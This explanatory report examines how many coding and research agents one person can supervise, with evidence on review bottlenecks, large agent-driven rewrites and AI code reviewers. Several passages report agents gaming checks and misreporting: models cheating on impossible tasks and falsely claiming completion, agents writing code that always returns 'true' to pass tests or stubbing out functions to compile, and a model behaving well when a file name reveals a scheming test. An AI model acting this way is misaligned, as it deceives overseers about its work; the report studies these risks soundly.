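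The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied gave up on positive findings too easily and presented negative results from small experiments as conclusions. Viet Nguyen, who graded the data-change paper, called its step from a few failed attempts to a general impossibility "a huge leap". This weakness would be especially harmful in safety tests. In most research, a false negative means that someone abandons a good idea, but in a safety test it can be mistaken for good news, since the negative result is often that the agent looked for deception and found none.

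If a model misbehaves in none of 100 independent test conversations, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as 3 percent (the upper limit at 95 percent confidence). Suppose that 22 of those conversations ended without an answer, as in GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment. A script that counts bad answers would still report zero out of 100, because a missing answer contains no misbehaviour. But only 78 conversations provided any evidence, which raises the limit to almost 4 percent. If the model tends to misbehave on long tasks, and those were the ones that ended early, the test could have missed nearly all the misbehaviour.

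Agents can also spoil a safety test in ways that people wouldn't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming, the covert pursuit of a hidden goal, in a file with "scheming" and "test" in its name. If the model under test can see the file name, it may behave well because the name reveals what is being tested, and the results would look excellent.

Combining many results can also make researchers far too confident, even if each result is correct in its own terms. Suppose they start with even odds that a new model is scheming, and ten papers each halve those odds. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1 percent. If they all depend on one assumption and contain no separate information, they count as one paper, and the probability is still 33 percent. A person who checks the papers one at a time would not find this problem,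 however carefully they read.

Bowkis and colleagues also argue that training makes agents' remaining errors harder to find, because agents learn to produce work that people approve of. The overall effect depends on how training removes errors. Suppose ten of 100 results have errors a reviewer would notice and two have errors a reviewer would miss. If training removes nine of the ten noticeable errors and neither of the hidden ones, reviewers will catch one of the three remaining errors, compared with ten of twelve before, but the same two will get through. More errors will get through if training turns noticeable errors into hidden ones, for example by teaching agents to write a better justification for a bad experiment.

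Models appear to cheat more on harder tasks, which is a problem here too. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of impossible programming tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29 percent of cases. Both models are several releases old, but a researcher who asks for proof that a model is safe may be asking for something impossible without knowing it beforehand.

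Bowkis and colleagues accept that many of agents' current errors are fairly easy to catch and that human safety research contains errors too. Nobody has measured whether agents' safety research contains more hidden errors than people's after the same amount of review. Their paper proposes an experiment that could help, in which one team uses an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team, using its own agents, tries to find them.

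Even without that experiment, there is a case for checking the reassuring safety results that a release decision depends on first, when a researcher doesn't have time to check all of the agents' safety results. An alarming result tends to get attention anyway, because someone will want to know whether it is real before delaying a release, while a reassuring one may go unchecked because it lets everybody move on.

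## How many agents do people direct in practice, and what stops them?

Running few agents is one way to avoid building up unchecked results, and most people do run few, though not necessarily for that reason. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency*, from the company that supplied Chen and Stratton's data, counts how many Claude Code sessions each user had active at once over 30 days. Eighty-four percent never had more than two, 11.4 percent peaked at three, and 4.7 percent reached four or more. Even the people who reached four spent over 80 percent of their active time with a single agent.

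These figures probably understate how common parallel agents are among regular users. The median person who never started a second agent was active for 0.7 hours in the month and committed no code, compared with 32.5 hours for the median person who reached four. Many of the 84 percent may just have been trying the tool. The count also leaves out other companies' agents and helper agents that a session started by itself.

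A smaller dataset comes from professional researchers. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. While at least one agent was running, six of the seven averaged between 1.05 and 1.52 agents at once. The seventh averaged 2.32, despite often having ten or more terminal sessions open.

The other open sessions may have finished or stopped to ask something, so a count of open sessions can be several times the number of agents at work. The heaviest user also put a lot of effort into detailed plans and instructions for verifying the work, which sometimes let an agent run alone for one to three hours or more. If this person was busy with the agents the whole time, an average of 2.32 running agents means each hour of an agent's running time took about 26 minutes of attention.

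Models have improved a lot since January, so the averages may be higher now. Counts from AI laboratories are scarce. OpenAI's figure is 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work, or about 25 hours, which could mean three agents running through the working day or one running day and night.

### What people with six or seven agents say

First-hand accounts give higher numbers. In *The Code Review Bottleneck Is You*, Danjou describes running seven Claude sessions at once, each producing a pull request with tests. The limit is how much Danjou can review and merge before switching between tasks becomes too tiring, and Danjou thinks working this way also makes the reviews worse. With this setup, Danjou was on course to merge about twice as many pull requests in 2026 as in 2024 or 2025, up from about 330 a year to about 650, or just under three per working day.

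Danjou, whose company Mergify sells software for merging code, also argues that a reviewer can handle only as many pull requests as before. That is hard to reconcile with the doubling, because all 650 pull requests still needed a human review. Either Mergify's reviewers had time to spare or they now read less closely.

The programmer Simon Willison keeps several agents busy by giving most of them work that needs little review. In *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle*, Willison (2025) reports being able to review and merge only one significant change at a time, while other agents explain how a part of the code works, fix minor warnings, or build a quick prototype to test whether two libraries work together. Willison sometimes gives an agent a hard task just to see which files it changes, with no intention of keeping the code. A month later, Willison was up to six agents in six terminal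 windows.

The developer who writes as mldangelo also runs six agents, four of them on separate copies of one project. When a sound signals that an agent needs attention, mldangelo either merges the change or sends it back with one follow-up instruction. Superset's developers run seven each. Under the simple formula, a person can direct at most seven agents if each agent runs six times as long as a check takes.

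These accounts are poor evidence of what is typical, because people who run only two agents rarely write about it. They do show that one person can keep six or seven sessions going, and they are useful evidence of what that person finds hard. They are weaker evidence of how much doing so helps, because people can misjudge AI's benefits. In METR's first trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average, a result METR (2026) cites as a reason to doubt its own later survey of AI's benefits.

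### How much of the agents' work gets used

The number of agents someone starts is also a poor guide to how many results are worth keeping. Developers at Microsoft spent ten months using GitHub's Copilot agent on the core code of .NET, a widely used programming platform. Daily.dev, summarising their account, reports that the agent opened 878 pull requests and the team merged 535. The team's success rate of 67.9 percent apparently leaves out pull requests still open. If a rejected change takes as long to check as an accepted one, the team did about 1.5 reviews' worth of checking for every change it merged.

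The team merged 84.7 percent of changes that cleaned up or removed code but only 54.5 percent of those meant to make it faster. Proper setup instructions raised the overall merge rate from 41.7 to about 71 percent. According to daily.dev, the bottleneck had moved from writing code to reviewing it.

A Place for Mom, which helps families find care for older relatives, merged a larger share. Its team produced 3,478 pull requests in ten months and merged 2,822 of them, or 81 percent, after a ten-stage review by agents, according to the AAIF, an industry foundation for agent software. But a team can merge code that nobody understands. Austin Brown, a principal engineer at the company, calls this comprehension debt. He says an engineer can ship in two hours what once took two days, and then be unable to debug it in the middle of the night.

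Some teams produce more than their members could read. Jaloza (2026), in *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork*, reports 1,211 pull requests in one day for nine engineers at Microsoft. If they had split the checking and done nothing else for eight hours, they would have had less than four minutes for each pull request.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per engineer doesn't mean an eightfold rise in research, because coding is only part of the job. If the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output under every economic model Kwa tried. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. If the true figure is near two, research has increased much less than code, and review is only one of several possible reasons.

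### How one engineer supervised 64 agents

The rewrite of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, seems to far exceed the limit. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used agents to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust, mainly to prevent crashes and memory leaks. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that the original had 535,496 lines and that the job took 11 days, with one engineer supervising about 64 agents at peak. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used an early version of the company's Claude Fable 5.

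Nobody could have read all of that code in 11 days, which is 264 hours. Reading the original code once would take about 1,340 hours at 400 lines an hour, twice the careful reading speed in the inspection studies. The agents' change added more than a million lines. Even if Sumner worked 12 hours a day, each of 64 agents running throughout would have received an average of 28 seconds of attention per hour.

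Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, and Claude wrote the rules down in a guide. The agents then tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, at least two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. When the translation was complete, the Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors. The agents worked through these and then through the failing tests.

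Sumner mainly trusted Bun's existing test suite, which makes about 1.4 million separate checks on Linux. It was written in TypeScript, a third language, so it could test the new program as easily as the old one. The tests predated the translation, so they couldn't contain the translating agents' misunderstandings, unlike tests that an agent writes for its own code. Sumner confirmed that the tests were running and that nobody had deleted or skipped any.

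Sumner read a lot of the code side by side with the original, but mostly watched for recurring mistakes and changed the instructions that caused them. When the agents were replacing troublesome functions with empty ones to make the code compile, Sumner added a rule for the reviewing agents, and the problem stopped within a few hours. Correcting the instructions once saved Sumner from correcting the same mistake in hundreds of files. This works well when agents are doing many similar tasks, but less well when each is running a different experiment.

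Sumner reports 19 known regressions (features that worked before the rewrite and broke afterwards), all of which have since been fixed. That is very few for a program of this size, but the count covers only faults noticed in the eight weeks between the merge and Sumner's account, before the new version's full release. Over the same period, the rewrite fixed or helped to fix 128 older bugs.

Most of the regressions came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one, a necessary step was inside a debugging check. Zig always runs such a step, but Rust leaves the whole check out of the version users receive. A person comparing the two files line by line could easily have missed the difference. In another, an agent left a placeholder of 64 where the original had 2,048, which cut the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, fewer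 than some real projects needed.

### Other rewrites and how much people read

GitHub used agents to rewrite the software that runs its Copilot agent, producing more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks. Stephen Toub, who led the work, describes it in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) as unaffordable before agents. The company advertised the rewrite as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, considers that true only in a narrow sense. Toub's teammates reviewed the work and built the parts that connect it to other software.

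InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the team replaced the old code gradually, in 128 pull requests, while continuing to release new versions. The team relied on automated tests as well as human review, and Jovanović notes that no human read all 800,000 lines. The pull requests averaged about 6,250 lines, so at 400 lines an hour, each would take nearly 16 hours to read and all of them would take 2,000 hours. Three or four people reading full time could have done that in 14.5 weeks.

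Danjou's company made the opposite choice when it moved a smaller program from Python to Rust. Danjou can't write Rust, but the old program was still in use and defined what each command should do. The team divided the work into pull requests of a few hundred lines, small enough to review in one sitting. Danjou estimates that agents could have generated the code in a few days, but the project took three weeks to a month, mostly because of review.

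So having an existing program to compare with doesn't remove the review limit by itself. Danjou's team had a working version and still spent most of the time reading, while Sumner accepted a program that no person had read in full. The better choice depends on how completely the tests or the old program define correct behaviour. Willison (2026) quotes a developer who translated part of a JavaScript engine into about 25,000 lines of Rust in two weeks and required its output to match the old version's byte for byte. Chacon reports in *Grit* that agents rewrote Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, and that the result passes Git's entire test suite.

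### Does a new research question come with an answer key?

For some research tasks, the researcher has little reason to read every line of an agent's code. An agent might translate an old analysis script into a faster language, or speed up a training program that should still produce the same model. In both cases, the researcher can run the old and new versions and compare the outputs. A researcher with plenty of this work could run far more agents than the simple formula suggests.

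When the question is new, there is no old program to check the agents' work against. The researcher can first ask the agents to reproduce a published result, which tests the code on a case with a known answer. But the reproduction doesn't test the new data, method or comparison that makes the new result different from the published one. If the agents make a poor choice there, as they did in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the reproduction will still succeed.

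The graders in that study had something close to an answer key only because they had spent months on the same questions themselves. A researcher who had already done that would have little need for the agents. So although the Bun rewrite shows that one person can supervise dozens of agents when a test suite describes the right result in great detail, it gives little reason to expect the same on open-ended research.

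### Ideas waiting for experiments

In many sciences, work piles up before there are any results to check. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported that AI saves them an average of nearly seven hours a week. They put most of that time back into research. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), an interview with Codreanu, adds that nearly half of the scientists reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

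Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to physical experiments and validation. The backlog of untested hypotheses is better evidence about experiments than about review, because an untested hypothesis has no result to read. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports from the same study that AI helps less in the laboratory. If cells take two weeks to grow, faster agents or faster reading won't shorten the wait.

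The backlog could also have grown because AI makes it easy to come up with hypotheses, including many that aren't worth testing. The survey asked about AI in general, and most of these scientists probably don't direct several agents. The scientists estimated the seven hours themselves. Google, which sells AI, ran the study with MIT researchers.

Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists, too, spend substantial time verifying AI output. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, treats validating AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and research funders. But validation involves much more than reading an agent's work, since it often means running another experiment.

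*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) gives more direct evidence of what scientists do with AI output. It analyses over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to OpenAI's ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of requests, and did so more often when a request needed more scientific expertise. As with silent approvals, it is hard to tell whether they checked the output from the other two-thirds.

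### Computing power, worthwhile tasks and attention

Researchers whose experiments run on computers have to wait for processors, much as others wait for cells to grow. Suppose a researcher has enough processors to run two one-hour experiments at a time and needs 15 minutes to check each result. Checking the two results produced each hour would take only half of the researcher's time, but a third agent would have to wait for a processor.

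Some AI experiments need much more computing power. In Epoch AI's test of whether agents could invent a training method, each agent had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time. A researcher with eight processors would need about 16 days to supply that to one agent. In such experiments, the researcher would usually run out of computing power long before running out of time for checking. Checking is more likely to limit a researcher who runs small experiments on a large cluster.

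People can also run out of tasks worth giving to an agent. METR looked at eight pull requests by one staff member and found that three and a half of them, counting one as half, were work this person wouldn't have done without AI. That work accounted for about 47 percent of the time all eight would have taken by hand. In an internal Anthropic survey that METR cites, the share of such work was 27 percent. Some of this extra work may be valuable, but METR expects it to be worth less on average, which is one reason METR treats the time saved on agents' tasks as an upper limit on the gain in productivity. Epoch AI similarly warns that engineers using OpenAI's Codex would have built less, or built it differently, without AI.

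A researcher whose first two agents work on the main experiments may therefore have only minor improvements left for the sixth. Faster checking wouldn't make those improvements more useful. AI can suggest more ambitious work, and the scientists in Liao and colleagues' data often asked it what to investigate. But when developing a specific research question, they typically supplied the idea themselves and asked AI to refine or evaluate it.

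Writing instructions also takes time, but detailed instructions can shorten review. Willison finds code much easier to review when he has already chosen the approach and written a detailed specification, because he doesn't have to work out what the code is for. If ten extra minutes of writing save 15 minutes of checking, each task takes five minutes less of the researcher's time, so they can direct more agents.

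It is harder to tell how much of the limit is attention. Jellyfish Research suggests that people struggle to attend to more than one or two agents, which would explain why even heavy users spend most of their time with one. But those users might also have had only one task ready, or their agents might have finished too quickly to overlap, and usage records look the same in each case. In Danjou's account, the agents keep producing pull requests while the person directing them tires, which supports the attention explanation.

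Colleagues' agents add to the review load. Kwa ran a game at METR in which a manager and two researchers acted out two working days with imagined future agents. By the second day, one researcher was fully occupied with understanding his colleagues' work. The game shows only what the players expected, but the outcome is plausible. If five researchers each produce 16 checked results a day, and each spends two minutes on every result from the other four, that takes each of them more than two hours a day.

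## Can AI reviewers do the reading?

When agents produce more work than people can read, other agents can read it instead. Many companies already do this. At the company with the doubling target, software reviewed 84 percent of changes by April 2026. Whether this lets a person direct more agents depends on how many faults AI reviewers catch and whether someone still has to read the work after them.

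### How an AI reviewer works

An AI reviewer is usually an agent that looks for faults in a change. In the tests for *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, it got a copy of the project, the change, and the pull request's title and description. Nobody told it that the change contained a known bug. It typically looked at the change and the project's history, searched and read other files, then listed problems, most serious first. Claude Opus 5, the best of ten models, listed about six problems per change. Its reviews took about ten minutes and cost about three dollars each.

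Reading and searching made up 75 percent of the agents' steps, and running code only 8 percent. Running code can reveal faults that are hard to see by reading. In one task, Opus 5 ran a video downloader's code on nine archived livestream pages and found that the code could identify the video on only two of them.

The AI reviewer's list of problems can advise a person, or a program can use it to decide whether to accept the change. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) tests CrossAudit, which can work either way. Its AI reviewer marks each problem as blocking or advisory, and ordinary code works out the verdict. A blocking problem either stops the change or sends it to a person, depending on the project's settings. A blocked change goes back to the agent that wrote it, by default for up to three rounds.

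Most AI reviewers have only given advice. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, studied 3,109 pull requests from a public collection of agents' work. Where only automated reviewers had commented, no reviewer had approved the change or formally requested revisions. Meta's RADAR and the Copilot setting GitHub introduced in September, however, let software approve changes.

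An AI reviewer's advice frees a researcher to direct more agents only if it lets them read less. A person who still reads the whole change may catch a fault that the AI reviewer missed, but every false alarm takes some of their time. If the AI reviewer approves changes alone, a fault it misses goes into the project, while a false alarm mostly uses computing time.

### The case for ending mandatory human review

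Monperrus argues that agents should approve most changes. Teams review code to find faults, enforce standards, spread knowledge and keep everyone aware of changes, and Monperrus claims that agents can do each of these at lower cost.

An agent can look for faults by tracing data through the program and comparing the change with the whole test suite, whereas a person mostly sees the changed lines. It can also check systematically for known types of security weakness. Simple programs already enforce formatting, and agents can enforce conventions for naming and library use. Colleagues now spread knowledge when they happen to explain something in a comment, while an agent could explain every change and update the documentation for each one. Monperrus accepts that teams would lose informal conversations and suggests replacing them with pair programming and mentoring. The paper gives no separate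 argument for team awareness.

The second claim is that having agents write code and people review it won't work. Reviewers can't see subtle errors in plausible code just by reading it, so they approve code that looks right and passes the tests. Faster agents also lengthen the review queue, which pressures reviewers to read even less.

Third, Monperrus believes that the drawbacks of human review already outweigh its benefits for most routine changes. Review takes up working hours, often delays a change by more than a day, and causes friction between colleagues. These drawbacks stay the same as agents improve, while the number of faults that only a person would catch keeps falling.

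Testing this claim would require a count of the faults people find after an agent has reviewed the same work. The paper gives no such count and lists a controlled comparison of agents and human reviewers as future research. In the abstract of the June 2026 version, Monperrus relies only on the first two claims.

People would still review high-risk changes, new designs, and regulated code for which a named person must be legally responsible. For other changes, they would see at most a summary of what the agents agreed on, and would step in when the agents were unsure. The agents would therefore need to recognise when they are unsure. Monperrus proposes training them to abstain and requiring several independent agents to agree before a change is accepted.

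### A team that forbids human review

StrongDM, a security software company, has gone further. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes how the company's three-person AI team works under rules that forbid people to write or review code. According to StrongDM, people only state what the software should do and correct the system that produces it.

The team first relied on tests, but agents cheated by writing code that always returned "true". It then wrote scenarios, which describe what a user does from start to finish, and often stored them outside the codebase. An AI model judges the outcomes. The team's main measure, "satisfaction", is the share of scenario runs that would probably satisfy the user. To run thousands of scenarios an hour, the team built imitations of six outside services, including Slack and Google Docs.

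In *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) compares the scenarios to hiring outside testers, which is expensive but very effective. Willison visited the team in October 2025 and was surprised to see unreviewed code in software that manages users' permissions. McCarthy recommends spending at least $1,000 per engineer per day on AI models, or about $20,000 a month, and Willison finds the method far less interesting at that price.

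McCarthy gives no figures for faults that reached users, so the account shows that a team can work this way, but not how reliable its software is. A researcher could borrow the idea of hidden scenarios by planting an effect of known size in a copy of the data and checking whether the agents' analysis finds it. That would test the method, though the real data could still contain a problem that the copy doesn't have.

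### What people know that AI reviewers don't

Much of what a reviewer needs to know about a project isn't written down. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 32 percent of respondents said AI reviewers lacked unwritten knowledge about the project at least half the time. Benchmark results also suggest this. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* found that agents' performance dropped by up to 25.5 percent on two large private projects. In those projects, only 23 percent of the bugs were visible in the changed lines alone, compared with 46 percent in public projects, and this difference explained about a fifth of the drop.

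Reviewers also have to know what the change was for. Dong examined 57 faulty programs that AI reviewers from three model families had all failed to flag. Two AI raters judged that in 44 of them, the instructions didn't specify what the program should do in the case where it failed. Nobody could find such a fault just by comparing the program with its instructions. The researcher who set the task may know what they intended, which an AI reviewer can't learn from the instructions.

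AI reviewers can also rely too much on descriptions of the work they are checking. In one benchmark task, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both stated what the condition was supposed to do. AI reviewers could make the same mistake with a write-up that describes the intended experiment instead of the one the agent ran. Models have done poorly at choosing between research proposals, which is another reason not to rely on them to judge whether an experiment answers the question.

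Another objection, accountability, would apply even if AI reviewers caught every fault. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that StrongDM's approach inverts the way we assign responsibility for software and that regulation isn't ready for it. Newman and colleagues note that guidelines from Debian, a free operating system, and OWASP, a software security foundation, require human review of every pull request.

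Monperrus replies that automated tests and security scanners already block or release software without a named person responsible for each decision, and that companies could govern AI review in the same way. This is reasonable for routine software but less convincing for a scientific paper, which has named authors. Those authors can answer for work they didn't check line by line, as the head of a laboratory answers for technicians' measurements, but they have to be able to explain how they know the work is right.

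### How many faults AI reviewers catch

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* tested models on 1,000 bugs from public projects. Reviewers had caught half of them before the change was merged, and developers had found the other half later. Opus 5 identified 71.9 percent of the bugs in its first five comments, compared with 47.7 percent for Opus 4.6, a model about five months older. Newer models have come out since, so today's figure is probably higher.

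Opus 5 caught 64 percent of the bugs that human reviewers had missed, and together they would have caught 82 percent of all the bugs. Of every 100 bugs, people therefore catch about ten that Opus 5 misses, which gives a rough value for the figure missing from Monperrus's cost argument. Suppose one change in five contains a bug and a person needs 15 minutes to read each change. Reading 100 changes then takes 25 hours and finds about two bugs that the agent missed. That is about 12 hours per bug, which is too long to spend finding a misplaced button but not long for finding an error in a paper's main result. The estimate leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet.

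Agents opened the file containing the bug in 95.6 percent of runs, commented on that file in 80.2 percent, and identified the bug in 56.2 percent. The main difficulty was recognising the bug, so giving an AI reviewer more files to read may not help much.

The benchmark doesn't report false alarms, but Dong reports them for several kinds of AI-written work and for datasets. The table shows how often the reviewer, an OpenAI model, raised a blocking problem.

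| What the AI reviewed | Readings | Faulty items flagged | Sound items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short programs that had passed the visible tests | 8 | 30% | 16% |
| Scientific code | 1 | 62% | 20% |
| Scientific code | 8 | 73% | 36% |
| Small datasets, half with planted faults | 4 | 46% | 3% |

The first row is the most relevant to someone who already runs tests, because it counts only faults that tests had missed. Even with eight readings, the reviewer flagged fewer than a third of them. The figures also depend heavily on the instructions. Those for scientific code come from a version of the task that asked about one step of a problem. When the task began with the whole problem, eight readings flagged 69 percent of the sound code, partly because code for a single step didn't solve the whole problem. Some of the code counted as sound may also have been wrong, since the benchmark's own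 tests have errors.

Suppose agents deliver 100 results, ten of them wrong, and one AI reading does as well as it did on the scientific code. It flags about six wrong results and 18 right ones. A researcher who checks only those 24 spends six hours instead of 25. If they catch half of the wrong results they read, they remove three, compared with five if they had read all 100. They get about 60 percent of the benefit in about a quarter of the time. They might catch more than half, because each flag comes with a reason. Eight AI readings would flag 16 more results than one reading, but only one of those 16 would be wrong.

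Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) reported less favourable results in *CR-Bench-v2*, where the best systems caught about a third of known defects. They tested older models, though, most of which saw only the changed lines. Google's Gemini Code Assist made useful comments 78 percent of the time but caught only 8 percent of the defects. A researcher who judges a reviewer by how sensible its comments sound could therefore badly overestimate how many defects it catches.

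*PROBE* (2026) compared agents' bug reports with the bugs that maintainers had fixed. No agent found more than 21 percent of those bugs, and at most 8.1 percent of an agent's reports matched one. Some of the other reports may describe real bugs that nobody has fixed, but someone would have to read them to find out.

### Checking reported results and data

Dong also tested the checks a researcher needs most. In one experiment, an ordinary program traced each number in a report back to its source. It flagged all 49 reports that disagreed with the results file or the log, but none of the 25 where the report, results file and log all contained the same wrong number. The AI reviewer flagged 23 of those 25, usually by working out the answer from the code. In one case it calculated a value of 1 where the report gave 1,000.

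The AI reviewer also flagged 12 of 74 reports that were meant to be sound. Eight of these flags were correct, because Dong had accidentally introduced defects while preparing the reports. An apparent false alarm is therefore worth reading before anyone dismisses it.

When checking datasets, the AI reviewer noticed some mixed-up units and swapped columns that a fixed program missed. But it caught none of the 20 datasets with duplicated rows, and none of the 20 with shuffled values in the column to be predicted. Together, the two flagged 112 of 140 faulty datasets, compared with 92 for the program alone and 65 for the AI reviewer alone. All the reports and datasets were small, and nobody can recalculate the result of a week-long training run by reading its code.

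### When the writer and the reviewer are similar models

A review by the model that wrote the work may repeat its misunderstandings, just as the agent's own tests can. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) tested this with planted errors. Two reviews by the model that wrote the work caught 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model caught 56.7 percent. But two reviews by a strong different model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the benefit doesn't depend on using both models as reviewers.

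The reviewer's ability matters too. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reviewed draft code, which was then changed in response. Claude's reviews of GPT-5.5's drafts repaired 26 failing programs and broke 5 working ones. GPT-5.5's reviews of Claude's drafts repaired 3 and broke 13. Claude's reviews of its own drafts repaired 3 and broke 3. A researcher who uses a weaker model as a second reader should probably let it report problems but not trigger changes automatically.

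Several different reviewers catch more faults, as Monperrus expects, but if any one of them can block a change, their false alarms also add up. When Dong combined 20 readings by three model families, they flagged 48 percent of the faulty short programs. They also flagged 36 percent of the sound ones, which agents would redo needlessly if they had to redo all flagged work.

### What happens in projects that use AI review

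The largest study of AI review in practice, *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, covers 1.02 million pull requests in 207 public projects. Decisions took less time per line of code in two of its three groups of projects, but the quality of the review process did not improve in any group. The study did not count bugs.

The study used six warning signs, such as a change of more than 500 lines, a decision that took over two days, or one reviewer handling at least half of an author's pull requests. At least one sign appeared in 69 to 76 percent of human-only reviews and in 78 to 94 percent of reviews involving AI. Most of the difference came from repeated use of the same reviewer, which is almost inevitable when a project has one AI reviewer that reads everything. The study therefore can't show whether AI reviewers let more faults through.

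It does show how some reviews became faster. When an agent reviewed first, it usually posted a summary and a person answered with one short comment. One person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the change was merged. AI review doesn't always save time, though. In *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), a company study of older tools, developers resolved 73.8 percent of the AI's comments, but the average time to close a pull request rose from just under six hours to more than eight.

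Chowdhury and colleagues found that 45.2 percent of pull requests merged when only automated reviewers had commented, compared with 68.4 percent when only people had. They also examined the 98 pull requests that had only automated reviews and closed without merging. Classifying the comments mainly by keywords, they found that in 60 percent of these pull requests, fewer than a third of the comments concerned a serious problem. They conclude that noisy comments contribute to abandonment.

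The data don't establish that. The researchers did not measure comments on merged pull requests, and those comments may have been just as noisy. People may also have ignored some changes because nobody wanted them, leaving only automated comments. And a reviewer that correctly finds bad code should lower the merge rate. More than a third of the 98 had comments from GitHub's security scanner, which is not a general code reviewer.

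### Why people who use AI review still struggle to keep up

Newman and colleagues tested four measures of how much developers used AI review or saw its comments. None was associated with less difficulty keeping up with the volume of reviews, and people who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty. Yet 78 percent of respondents said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, while 4 percent said it had made them worse, and 68 percent said AI had made their reviews faster.

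People with too much to review have the most reason to adopt these tools, so these results don't show that the tools fail. One developer built a review agent after realising that reviews could fill eight hours a day. Suppose overloaded reviewers rate their difficulty at eight out of ten and a tool lowers it to six, while colleagues who rate theirs at four don't use the tool. A survey would then find more difficulty among users even though the tool had helped all of them. There were also few non-users to compare with, since 82 percent had used AI for review and only 1 percent had no experience of it.

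The favourable ratings are also weak evidence, because people can misjudge how much AI helps them, as METR's first trial showed. Even in this survey, 54 percent said AI comments missed important problems at least half the time, and 46 percent worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after they had relied on AI.

A backlog can also grow while reviews get faster. If a tool lets someone review 13 changes in the time 10 used to take, but colleagues' agents now send 20, the reviewer falls further behind. A researcher who directs the agents can avoid this by not using all the saved time to start more agents.

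## What else lets one person check more work?

A researcher who falls behind even with AI reviewers has four other options. They can make each result quicker to check, read only the results where a mistake would matter most, replace some of the reading with automated checks, or start fewer agents.

### Making results easier to check

A researcher who gets only a number and a summary has to reconstruct how the agent arrived at them. If asked, the agent can supply most of the missing information. It can log every run, including the failed ones, plot the raw data next to the averages, and write a reproduction script, a short program that recreates the reported number from the original data. In Epoch AI's pilot experiment, 22 percent of runs ended without an answer, and a count of empty answers in the log would have exposed the fault in seconds.

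The reviewer's evidence has to come from running code, because an agent's description of its work can leave out the same things its conclusion leaves out. But a reproduction script shows only that the code produces the reported number, so it would also reproduce a score inflated by leaked test data.

Producing the extra evidence takes some running time and gives the researcher more to look at. Measurements of how much checking time it saves are hard to find. If it cut a check from 15 minutes to 10, a researcher checking full-time could check six results an hour instead of four.

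Rahman and colleagues point out that even an unfinished change can be easy to review if its author explains its purpose and admits what is still uncertain. A researcher can therefore ask each agent to list the choices it made and say which ones it is unsure about.

Newman and colleagues asked developers which practices, apart from AI tools, they had used or seen used, and which two had helped most with reviewing. The table shows some of the results.

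| Practice | Had used it or seen it used | Put it among the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain the purpose of the change and their decisions | 36% | 26% |
| Teams write down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Managers encourage or reward reviewing | 27% | 16% |
| Authors ask for review only when the change is ready | 41% | 15% |
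| Projects block changes above a certain size | 18% | 11% |
| Teams assign more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% |
| Teams hold training or sessions for sharing tools | 12% | 10% |

These are respondents' opinions, and nobody measured whether the practices improved reviews. The ranking also favours common practices. Training ranked low, but few respondents had seen any, so it may be more useful than its rank suggests. Adding people or hours ranked poorly for a practice that nearly a third of respondents had seen.

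In a research group, the top practice, self-review, means that the person who knows what the task was for reads the agent's work first, instead of a colleague. This helps the colleague but doesn't reduce that person's work, and a researcher who works alone already does it.

The second practice transfers better, because a researcher may not know what the agent decided along the way. One engineering manager in the study asks the team to write a plan explaining the design and the reasons for it, and to keep the plan with the change. An agent can do the same, although a poor explanation can make the reader overconfident, as happened in the experiment with faulty assertions.

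Written guidance can also backfire. One developer told Newman and colleagues that agents sometimes follow documented decisions more strictly than anyone intended.

### Reading where a mistake would cost most

In the same survey, 36 percent of respondents said they judged how risky a change was before deciding how closely to read it. Thirty percent had narrowed the part of the code they review, and 21 percent grouped related reviews to switch topics less often. When respondents ranked such habits by helpfulness, the top ones were nearly tied, so the survey gives little reason to prefer one of them over another.

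A rough calculation shows when a check is worth the time. Suppose 5 percent of results are wrong and the researcher catches half of the wrong ones they check. One check in 40 then finds a fault. At 15 minutes each, 40 checks take ten hours, so checking a result saves time only if a missed fault would waste more than ten hours.

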